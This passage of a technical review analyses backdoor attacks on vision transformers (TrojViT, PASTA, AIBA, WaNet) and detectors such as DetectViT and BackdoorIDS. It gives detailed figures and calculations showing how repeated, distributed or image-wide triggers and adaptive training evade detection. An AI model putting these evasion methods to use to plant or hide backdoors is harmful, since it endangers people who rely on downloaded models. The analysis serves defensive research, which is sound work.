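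BackdoorIDS misses 95% of TrojViT images. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the backdoor being in the classification head, the final part of the model, which turns the embedding into a label. They say that triggered embeddings are indistinguishable from clean ones because the encoder is untouched. But the trigger must change the embedding, because the label changes and the head receives only the embedding. The shift must be too small or too gradual for the clustering to detect, perhaps because TrojViT's several patches disappear one after another. A test that counts label changes includes the head, which is probably why the patch-processing detector still caught most of these images.

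Their explanation for the Low-Frequency attack has a similar flaw. They suggest that its trigger leaves embeddings looking like clean ones. If so, BackdoorIDS would flag triggered and clean images equally often, but it flagged none of the 500 triggered images and 26% of the clean ones. Triggered images must have been unusually stable under masking, as they would be if the trigger survived the whole sequence. DeDe, the image-reconstructing detector, had an AUC of 0.00 on the same attack, so its scores separated the two groups perfectly but in the wrong direction. The embeddings therefore do distinguish triggered images from clean ones, but both detectors expect the opposite difference.

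The three-quarter cut-off also limits BackdoorIDS. BadViT's one-patch trigger sits in the top left corner, and one 14-pixel cell covers most of it. A random order reaches that cell within the first three quarters of the steps only about 75% of the time. If it doesn't, and the trigger stays active, the sequence contains no jump. The measured TPR of 80.79% is close to that figure.

DetectViT can't run on a CNN, and it needs a classification token. The SigLIP encoders in many multimodal models don't have one, so the two scores would have to be redefined for them. Huang and colleagues concede that DetectViT also can't detect attacks that use a natural but unusual kind of image as the trigger, with no added pattern.

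### Attackers who train against the scores

An attacker who knows about DetectViT can add a penalty for high scores while training the backdoor. Huang and colleagues tested a penalty on one score and on both. The last column, calculated from their TPR and ASR, gives the share of triggered images on which the attack succeeds and the detector raises no alarm.

| Attack | Penalised score | TPR (%) | ASR (%) | Clean accuracy (%) | Successful and unflagged (%) |
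|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadViT | none | 100.00 | 100.00 | 83.04 | 0 |
| BadViT | overlap | 100.00 | 99.84 | 81.67 | 0 |
| BadViT | both | 100.00 | 100.00 | 40.66 | 0 |
| BadCLIP | none | 100.00 | 99.99 | 61.39 | 0 |
| BadCLIP | overlap | 100.00 | 99.96 | 61.06 | 0 |
| BadCLIP | both | 0.32 | 14.93 | 61.42 | about 15 |
| BadVision | none | 96.00 | 99.00 | 85.40 (caption score) | 3 to 4 |
| BadVision | unevenness | 0.00 | 35.00 | 85.20 | 35 |
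| BadVision | both | 0.00 | 11.00 | 83.00 | 11 |

Penalising only the overlap did not help BadViT or BadCLIP evade detection. The attention heads stopped converging on one spot but became unevenly focused, which the other score detected. Penalising both scores ruined BadViT's clean accuracy without hiding the trigger, and it cut BadCLIP's attack success rate to 14.93%.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the two signals are "unavoidable fingerprints of ViT backdoors" that an attacker can't suppress without destroying the attack. The BadVision rows contradict this. With a penalty on unevenness alone, the detector caught nothing, caption quality hardly changed, and 35% of attacks still worked, which is far from zero even allowing for the small sample of 100 images. The BadCLIP result also looks worse for the defender in the last column, where the share of attacks that get through rises from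 none to about 15%. At that rate, an attacker who can submit several pictures needs about seven tries on average to succeed. The data do support a weaker claim made elsewhere in the paper, that evading detection lowers either attack success or model quality.

TrojViT isn't in the table because its results were identical to the last digit under every penalty. TrojViT doesn't change the encoder's weights, so a penalty on encoder training can't affect it. Huang and colleagues instead take the identical results as evidence that their signals generalise to any trigger that influences attention. To test that, they would have needed to penalise the scores while the attacker optimises the trigger's pixels, which they didn't do.

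The tests also can't show that evasion is impossible, because an attack may fail just because the attacker trained it poorly. Huang and colleagues report one result for each penalty and don't say how strongly they weighted it. A weaker penalty on BadViT might have kept more accuracy, and a gradual one might have kept more of BadCLIP's ASR.

The arithmetic of attention doesn't guarantee these signals either. DetectViT uses only the attention weights $A$, while a layer's output, $Av$, also depends on the value vectors. A patch with a weight of 0.01 and a value vector 50 times larger than usual contributes as much as a patch with a weight of 0.5 and an ordinary value vector. DetectViT also uses only the classification token's row, so a trigger could first spread its influence from patch to patch, after which the classification token could attend to the image normally. Whether an attacker can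 train a ViT to do this reliably is an open question. The PASTA attack is some evidence that they can. Liu and colleagues trained it to keep a triggered image's attention map close to the clean image's, and its ASR stayed at about 99% or higher on all four datasets. However, their penalty measures a different quantity from DetectViT's scores.

BackdoorIDS has had no comparable test. Its paper includes no attacker who adapts to the defense, but the Low-Frequency result suggests that one could easily evade it with a trigger that keeps working as most of the image is removed.

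### Evidence from other groups

The comparison that favours DetectViT comes from the six people who invented both detectors, and no other group appears to have tested either one. They had no reason to deliberately weaken their earlier method, but the 8 by 8 grid suggests that better settings for it exist.

*The Platonic Defense* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compares the suspect encoder's embedding of an image with embeddings of the same image from trusted encoders, such as DINOv2 and CLIP. Images that one encoder places close together tend to be close together in separately trained encoders too. A trigger breaks this pattern because the suspect encoder places a triggered cat image among the trucks, while the trusted encoders still place it among the cats.

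Chen and colleagues train a small transformer to score how well a suspect model's embedding of an image matches trusted embeddings. It trains on clean images, pairing the suspect's embedding with trusted embeddings of the same image for matches and of a different image for mismatches. The defender needs no triggered images or labels, and flags an image when the mismatch score is high. Since the method doesn't rely on disabling the trigger, it should also detect triggers that survive masking, which BackdoorIDS fails to detect.

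The defence comes with a proof that an ideal scoring function separates matched from mismatched pairs by at least the mutual information between the suspect and trusted embeddings, which measures how much one reveals about the other. The proof covers only random mismatches, but an attacker chooses the mismatch. A trigger that makes the model mistake one breed of dog for a similar one would disturb the agreement between embeddings far less than one that makes it mistake cats for trucks. The defence also assumes that the trusted encoders are clean, but encoders trained on the same poisoned web images could share a backdoor.

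## How do distributed, repeated and image-wide triggers evade these defenses?

Random patch drops and attention-guided blocking work best against a trigger in one place. An attacker can instead divide a trigger among several patches, repeat a complete trigger in many patches, or spread it over the whole image. A single black square can't fully cover any of these triggers. The effect of random drops is harder to predict because it depends on how much of the trigger must remain to activate the backdoor.

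### Dividing a trigger and repeating it

Suppose a defender drops 98 of a ViT's 196 patches and the trigger occupies ten patches. If each of the ten holds a complete copy and one surviving copy is enough, the attack fails only when all ten copies disappear. The chance of that is

$$\frac{\binom{186}{88}}{\binom{196}{98}} = \prod_{i=0}^{9} \frac{98-i}{196-i} \approx 0.00077,$$

or about 0.08%. If the attacker instead cuts one trigger into ten pieces and the model needs all of them, the attack works only when no piece disappears. Because the defender drops exactly half of the patches, that chance is also 0.08%. The same ten patches give an attack that almost always survives or one that almost never does.

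The table gives the calculated chance that a trigger still works after one random drop, assuming the model needs only the trigger.

| Trigger | 20 of 196 patches dropped | 98 of 196 patches dropped |
|---|---|---|
| One patch | 90% | 50% |
| Ten patches, all needed | 33% | 0.08% |
| Ten patches, any five needed | over 99.9% | 63% |
| Ten patches, any one needed | over 99.9% | 99.92% |

Dividing a trigger among patches therefore protects it from drops only if the model can still recognize it with some pieces missing. If the model needs every piece, the drop test of Doan and colleagues should catch the trigger more easily than a localized one, because even a light drop disables it two-thirds of the time.

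### Triggers in several patches: TrojViT and AIBA

*TrojViT* describes an attack that puts a piece of the trigger in each of the patches that most influence the target class, then makes a few changes to the model's weights to complete the backdoor. On DeiT-S and ImageNet, the ASR was 99.20% with one patch and 99.98% with nine, so the extra patches added little on unedited images. With nine patches, the trigger fooled the clean model 31.23% of the time, before any weights were changed. On ViT-Base, that figure was only 6.67%.

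*TrojViT* argues that its attack escapes both defences but reports no test of the patch-processing detector. It claims that this detector removes only backdoors inserted during training, whereas TrojViT can alter the weights of a running model. This is a misreading, because the detector tests each incoming image on whatever weights the model has at that moment. A defender who calibrated before the change would still have usable thresholds, because the attack lowers clean accuracy by less than 0.3 points on DeiT-S. *TrojViT* also argues that covering the most attended patch leaves the rest of the trigger in place. This argument is sound, and later measurements on TrojViT support it.

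Liu and colleagues' tests also suggest that the trigger can lose several pieces and still work. On the ten-class ImageNet subset, randomly dropping patches lowered TrojViT's ASR from 99.6% to 74.0%. *TrojViT* uses nine pieces on ViT-Base. If Liu and colleagues also used nine and dropped half of the patches, a trigger that works with any four pieces would survive 75% of the drops, while one that needs all nine would survive almost none. They don't report the share of patches they dropped, so this is only one reading that fits.

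Such a trigger would also defeat the drop test at the 10% setting that Doan and colleagues recommend. A drop would have to remove six of the nine pieces at once, which happens less than once in 10,000 drops. Only the shuffle test could then catch it. Shuffling left TrojViT's ASR at 93.2% and cut clean accuracy to 61.0%, so that test has a signal to use. This reliance on the shuffle test may be why the two independent measurements of the detector on TrojViT disagree so widely. A working shuffle test could produce the high detection rate that Huang and colleagues found, and a disabled one would explain most of the low rates that Liu and colleagues found.

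*Attention-Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers* (Wang, Wang and Jing, 2025) presents AIBA, which also spreads its trigger over several patches. According to Liu and colleagues, AIBA keeps the pattern faint and places it in regions that the model already attends to. The attention map then has no unusual peak, and a defender who blocks the hottest point covers part of the object, in clean images as well as triggered ones.

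Wang and colleagues tested AIBA against defences designed for ViTs and conclude that the backdoor is powerful and stealthy. Neither of the 2026 comparisons tests this conclusion. Liu and colleagues left AIBA out because they wanted triggers that work from any single patch, and Huang and colleagues did not include it in the nine attacks they used to compare their detectors. Whether AIBA survives random drops depends on how many pieces of its trigger the model needs. A faint trigger can still be easy to disable, as PASTA's single faint patch was the easiest of the one-patch triggers to disable by dropping.

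*Backdoor Attack Against Vision Transformers via Attention Gradient-Based Image Erosion* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a related attack, AGEB, which alters the pixels where the model's attention is most sensitive. The altered region differs between images, so a defense can't search for one pattern in one place. A test that counts label changes doesn't depend on the trigger's location, so AGEB's variable position alone doesn't defeat it.

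### PASTA: the same trigger in many patches

Liu and colleagues trained PASTA's backdoor to respond to its pattern in any patch, so an attacker can paste the pattern into any number of patches at inference. The table gives the ASR (%) on the ImageNet subset after each edit. For the third column, they shuffled the patches and then dropped some. The last row gives the same model's accuracy on clean images after the same edits, averaged over the four runs.

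| Copies of the trigger | Dropped | Shuffled | Both | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, same patch in every image | 38.2 | 43.0 | 34.0 | 38.4 |
| One, random patch | 37.4 | 43.0 | 33.6 | 38.0 |
| Ten, same patches in every image | 92.6 | 92.2 | 88.2 | 91.0 |
| Twenty, random patches | 96.0 | 96.6 | 93.0 | 95.2 |
| Clean accuracy | 80.5 | 71.5 | 54.4 | 68.8 |

With one copy of the trigger, triggered images lose the target label far more often than clean images lose their correct label. With ten or more copies, clean images lose their label more often. After both patch dropping and patch shuffling, the model labels only about half of the clean images correctly but still assigns nine in ten triggered images to the target class.

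The results for ten copies are good for the attacker but worse than the calculation predicts. If one surviving copy were always enough and half of the patches disappeared, drops should stop about 1 attack in 1,300, but they stopped about 1 in 13. One explanation is that a single copy doesn't always suffice in a damaged image. That can't be all of it. One copy survives a drop and still works 38.2% of the time, so ten copies that succeeded or failed independently would give

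$$1 - (1 - 0.382)^{10} \approx 99.2\%.$$

The measured 92.6% suggests that the failures cluster, with nearly every copy failing on some images. The remaining patches in those images may give strong evidence for the true class.

Repeating a trigger does more than provide backups in case some copies are dropped. Shuffling removes nothing, and a single copy works in almost any patch of an intact image, with an average ASR of 98.87%. But in shuffled images, the ASR fell to 43.0% with one copy, while ten copies kept it at 92.2%. Several copies apparently add up to a stronger signal, which can outweigh the scrambled surroundings or any damage the shuffle did to individual copies.

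### The detector and the block against PASTA

Doan and colleagues' detector did worse against many copies of the trigger than against one. Each cell gives the TPR and then the FPR, in per cent.

| Copies of the trigger | ImageNet subset | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, same patch | 31.4 / 9.2 | 8.8 / 15.2 | 73.4 / 11.0 | 0.0 / 9.0 |
| One, random patch | 23.2 / 10.0 | 10.6 / 6.4 | 54.0 / 8.0 | 0.0 / 8.8 |
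| Ten, same patches | 1.8 / 9.4 | 0.2 / 10.6 | 4.0 / 10.4 | 0.0 / 6.8 |
| Twenty, random patches | 2.2 / 9.6 | 0.2 / 11.4 | 3.0 / 9.6 | 0.0 / 10.4 |

With ten or twenty copies of the trigger, the detector never caught more than 4% of the triggered images. In all eight cases it flagged a larger share of clean images, so an alarm is weak evidence that the image is clean. CIFAR-10 gives the fairest measure of the effect of repetition because the drop test worked there with a single copy, and repetition cut the TPR from 73.4% to 4.0%. On CIFAR-100 the detector already missed every image with a single copy, so repetition could not lower the TPR further.

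The false positive rates in this table also show that the calibration was unsteady. Clean images contain no trigger, so a given model's FPR should not depend on how the attacker places copies of the trigger. On ImageNet, however, it was 15.2% in one run and 6.4% in another. If each rate comes from about 500 images, as the round figures suggest, chance alone would rarely produce a gap this large. The thresholds probably differed between runs, which would have changed the TPRs too.

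Attention-guided blocking failed against ten copies of the trigger. The attack success rate was 100% on three datasets and at least 99.99% on CIFAR-100, whether the copies stayed in the same patches or changed position from image to image. A block the size of one patch leaves at least nine of the ten copies uncovered. Blocking also lowered accuracy on clean images by about 24 points on CIFAR-10 and 17 on CIFAR-100.

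Blocking also did poorly against a single copy, this time because PASTA's trigger barely changes the attention map, so the defender has no peak to show where to block. On ImageNet, 90% to 97% of the single-copy attacks still worked after blocking. On the other three datasets, 40% to 61% did, perhaps because a black square anywhere in the image disturbs such a faint trigger.

### Why the shuffle test misses a trigger that survives shuffling

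The detector flagged only 2.2% of images carrying PASTA's repeated trigger on the ImageNet subset. The shuffle test should have caught more of them, because the twenty copies of the pattern keep their effect when the patches move. Liu and colleagues don't publish their thresholds, so any explanation of the low rate is an inference.

The most likely explanation is the flaw in the rule that disables the shuffle test when a tenth of the clean images never change label. The PASTA figures support this. With twenty copies of the trigger, the ASR after shuffling was 96.6%, so about 3.4% of shuffles moved a triggered image away from the target class. Over 20 trials, that is an average of 0.68 label changes per image, so at most 68% of the images can have one or more changes and at least 32% must have none. Any shuffle threshold of 1 or higher would flag all the images with no changes. Since the detector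 flagged only 2.2% of the images, the threshold must have been 0.

This argument assumes that the detector used 20 trials and the same shuffles as the separate robustness test. The argument is weaker if the detector used many more trials, because even stable images would then occasionally change label. A coding error that left out the shuffle test would produce the same pattern. The false positive rates stay near 10%, which is consistent with either explanation.

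If the inference is right, the detector's results on PASTA show that a drop test can't catch repeated triggers, as the survival calculation already implies. They provide little evidence about a shuffle test with a working threshold.

### Triggers that cover the whole image

An image-wide trigger such as WaNet's warp is in every patch, so if a defender drops 98 patches, the other 98 still carry it. In Liu and colleagues' tests, dropping or shuffling patches alone had little effect on the attack, and doing both lowered its ASR only from 92.4% to 82.4%. Doan and colleagues suggest that ViTs learn such triggers in a way that doesn't depend on position. The small loss under shuffling is consistent with this, because shuffled patches keep their local distortion but no longer line up with their neighbours.

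An attacker can plant such a trigger by poisoning only the training data. Doan and colleagues did this, and their ViTs reached an ASR of at least 99.7% on all three datasets. On TinyImageNet, the ViT with the WaNet backdoor had a clean accuracy of 77.48%, compared with 86.46% for the one with the BadNets square. A buyer who knew what accuracy to expect might notice that gap. On the other two datasets, the clean accuracies were within about a point of each other.

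Drop tests miss image-wide triggers by design, so detecting these triggers depends on the shuffle test, and the evidence on that is mixed. The detector caught most of the reflections on ViT in the original tests and every Low-Frequency image in the DetectViT paper, but almost none of the WaNet images in the PASTA paper. The two successes suggest that image-wide triggers evade the detector only under some conditions. They evade it when calibration has left the shuffle test unable to flag anything, and probably also when the clean images are nearly as stable as the triggered ones.

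Masking and repainting parts of the picture doesn't help either, because the uncovered patches that guide the repainting carry the trigger themselves.

### How far the PASTA results carry

PASTA's attacker is a malicious model provider. Doan and colleagues did not design their 2022 detector to stop such an attacker, so PASTA does not show that the detector fails against the attacks it was meant to catch. But this stronger attacker is the relevant one for a user who downloads a checkpoint, and the attack takes little compute. Training a very small ViT on CIFAR-10 took Liu and colleagues 56 minutes on one consumer graphics card.

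The gap between the two attackers may also be smaller than it looks. Repeating the trigger requires no extra work during training, because the attacker adds the copies only when presenting an image. Training has to produce a backdoor that works in many positions, and attackers who only poison data have done that in convolutional networks. BadViT's trigger also works in every patch, although Liu and colleagues tested it, like all the earlier attacks, with a single copy in its training position. Ten copies of it would probably have survived drops too. The comparison that favours PASTA therefore combines two advantages, a new trigger and permission to repeat it, and only repetition explains the jump from 38% to 91%.

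PASTA's claim to be inconspicuous rests on images with one copy. If each copy changes its own patch by an $l_2$ norm of $a$, ten copies change the image by

$$\sqrt{10\,a^2} \approx 3.2\,a,$$

and twenty by about $4.5a$. On the ImageNet subset, one copy has a norm of 2.1, so ten would have about 6.6 and twenty about 9.4. Both are far below the single BadNets patch at 42 and WaNet at 39, so the repeated trigger is probably still hard to see.

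The effect of repeating a trigger on attention is less certain. Liu and colleagues found that one copy changes the attention map little, but nobody has published the same measurement for ten or twenty copies. Many faint patches resemble a blended trigger, the kind that DetectViT's unevenness score is meant to catch. The DetectViT paper's adaptive attacks did not use repeated triggers, so it is not known whether repetition makes a trigger easier or harder to detect.

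The evidence that PASTA evades these defenses is also narrower than the evidence that it works. A single copy of the trigger succeeded more than 99% of the time, averaged over positions, on four other architectures, including ViT-Large and DeiT-Tiny, but the tests of dropping and shuffling cover only the ten-class subset. Those tests also compare ten fixed positions with twenty random ones, so they can't separate the effect of adding copies from the effect of varying their positions.

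### Defences proposed in reply

Liu and colleagues propose defending against their own attack by blurring each image slightly before the model classifies it. A Gaussian filter replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, which smooths out fine patterns. The table gives the ASR (%) after filtering for two window sizes. Before filtering, the ASR was at least 99.6% in every case.

| Copies of the trigger | ImageNet subset, 3 × 3 | ImageNet subset, 5 × 5 | CIFAR-10, 3 × 3 | CIFAR-10, 5 × 5 |
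|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, same patch | 62.3 | 1.2 | 91.2 | 27.5 |
| One, random patch | 34.4 | 0.8 | 78.3 | 18.2 |
| Ten, same patches | 100.0 | 4.5 | 100.0 | 82.2 |
| Ten, random patches | 99.2 | 3.3 | 99.8 | 61.3 |
| Twenty, random patches | 99.2 | 5.7 | 100.0 | 67.6 |

The larger filter nearly eliminates the attack on the ImageNet subset, even with twenty copies of the trigger, and it never lowered clean accuracy by more than 1.6 points. The smaller filter does not work against repeated triggers. On CIFAR-10, the larger filter lets through 61% to 82% of the attacks that use ten or more copies. Liu and colleagues don't explain why the results differ between the datasets.

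Before filtering, the model in this test labelled 80% to 86% of the clean ImageNet images correctly, compared with 96.0% in the main experiments. The filter tests evidently used a different model, perhaps the small ViT used elsewhere in the appendices. It would be worth repeating them on the ViT-Base model, where the triggers evaded detection.

Blurring works because PASTA's pattern is faint, and it has no particular effect on repetition. A bold square repeated ten times would probably survive it, and so would a warp, which moves the picture's content without adding a fine pattern. Liu and colleagues also didn't test an attacker who expects the filter and prepares for it during training. Besides relabelling images, though, blurring could serve as an extra check for faint triggers. A defender could classify each image with and without the blur and flag it if the label changes. That takes two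 runs of the model instead of 41, and on the ImageNet subset it would have caught about 94% of the images with twenty copies of the pattern.

*TrojViT* proposes a defence that stores the weights of the classification head as a product of smaller matrices, so an attacker who alters weights in a computer's memory has to change more of them for a weaker result. On four models the ASR fell from about 99% or more to between 69% and 77%, so most attacks still worked. The number of weights to change doubled for the smallest model and rose by 30% to 50% for the others. The defence does not protect against a provider who publishes a model file that already contains the backdoor.

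Another option is to change the detector's thresholds. Doan and colleagues write that better anomaly detection could improve on their percentile rule. The obvious improvement is for every test to flag images whose labels change either unusually often or unusually rarely, rather than only one of these. The results after shuffling and dropping together suggest where a second threshold would help most. Liu and colleagues' figures for the ImageNet subset are in per cent, and the last column is the difference in percentage points.

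| Trigger | Clean accuracy after both edits | ASR after both edits | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, one patch | 54.0 | 40.0 | −14 |
| BadViT, one patch | 51.8 | 42.0 | −10 |
| PASTA, one copy | 56.4 | 34.0 | −22 |
| TrojViT, several patches | 45.2 | 79.2 | +34 |
| DBIA, nine-patch square | 51.0 | 91.8 | +41 |
| WaNet, whole image | 51.8 | 82.4 | +31 |
| PASTA, ten copies | 56.4 | 88.2 | +32 |
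| PASTA, twenty copies | 51.8 | 93.0 | +41 |

The triggers that evade the drop test are at least 31 points more stable than the clean images. The one-patch triggers are less stable than clean images, so detecting them would require the upper threshold. Combining the edits also makes a zero threshold less likely, because few clean images keep the same label in every trial under such a severe edit. A defender can confirm this during calibration.

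Neither Doan and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues tested such a detector. Each added 10% threshold can raise the false positive rate by up to ten percentage points, unless the defender moves all the thresholds further out and misses more triggered images. An attacker who controls the number of trigger copies can also look for a number at which triggered images change label about as often as clean ones. Using several edits makes this harder, because dropping removes copies while shuffling on the model's own grid leaves them all in the image. A number of copies that gives a normal rate of label changes under one edit may make the label too stable under the other.
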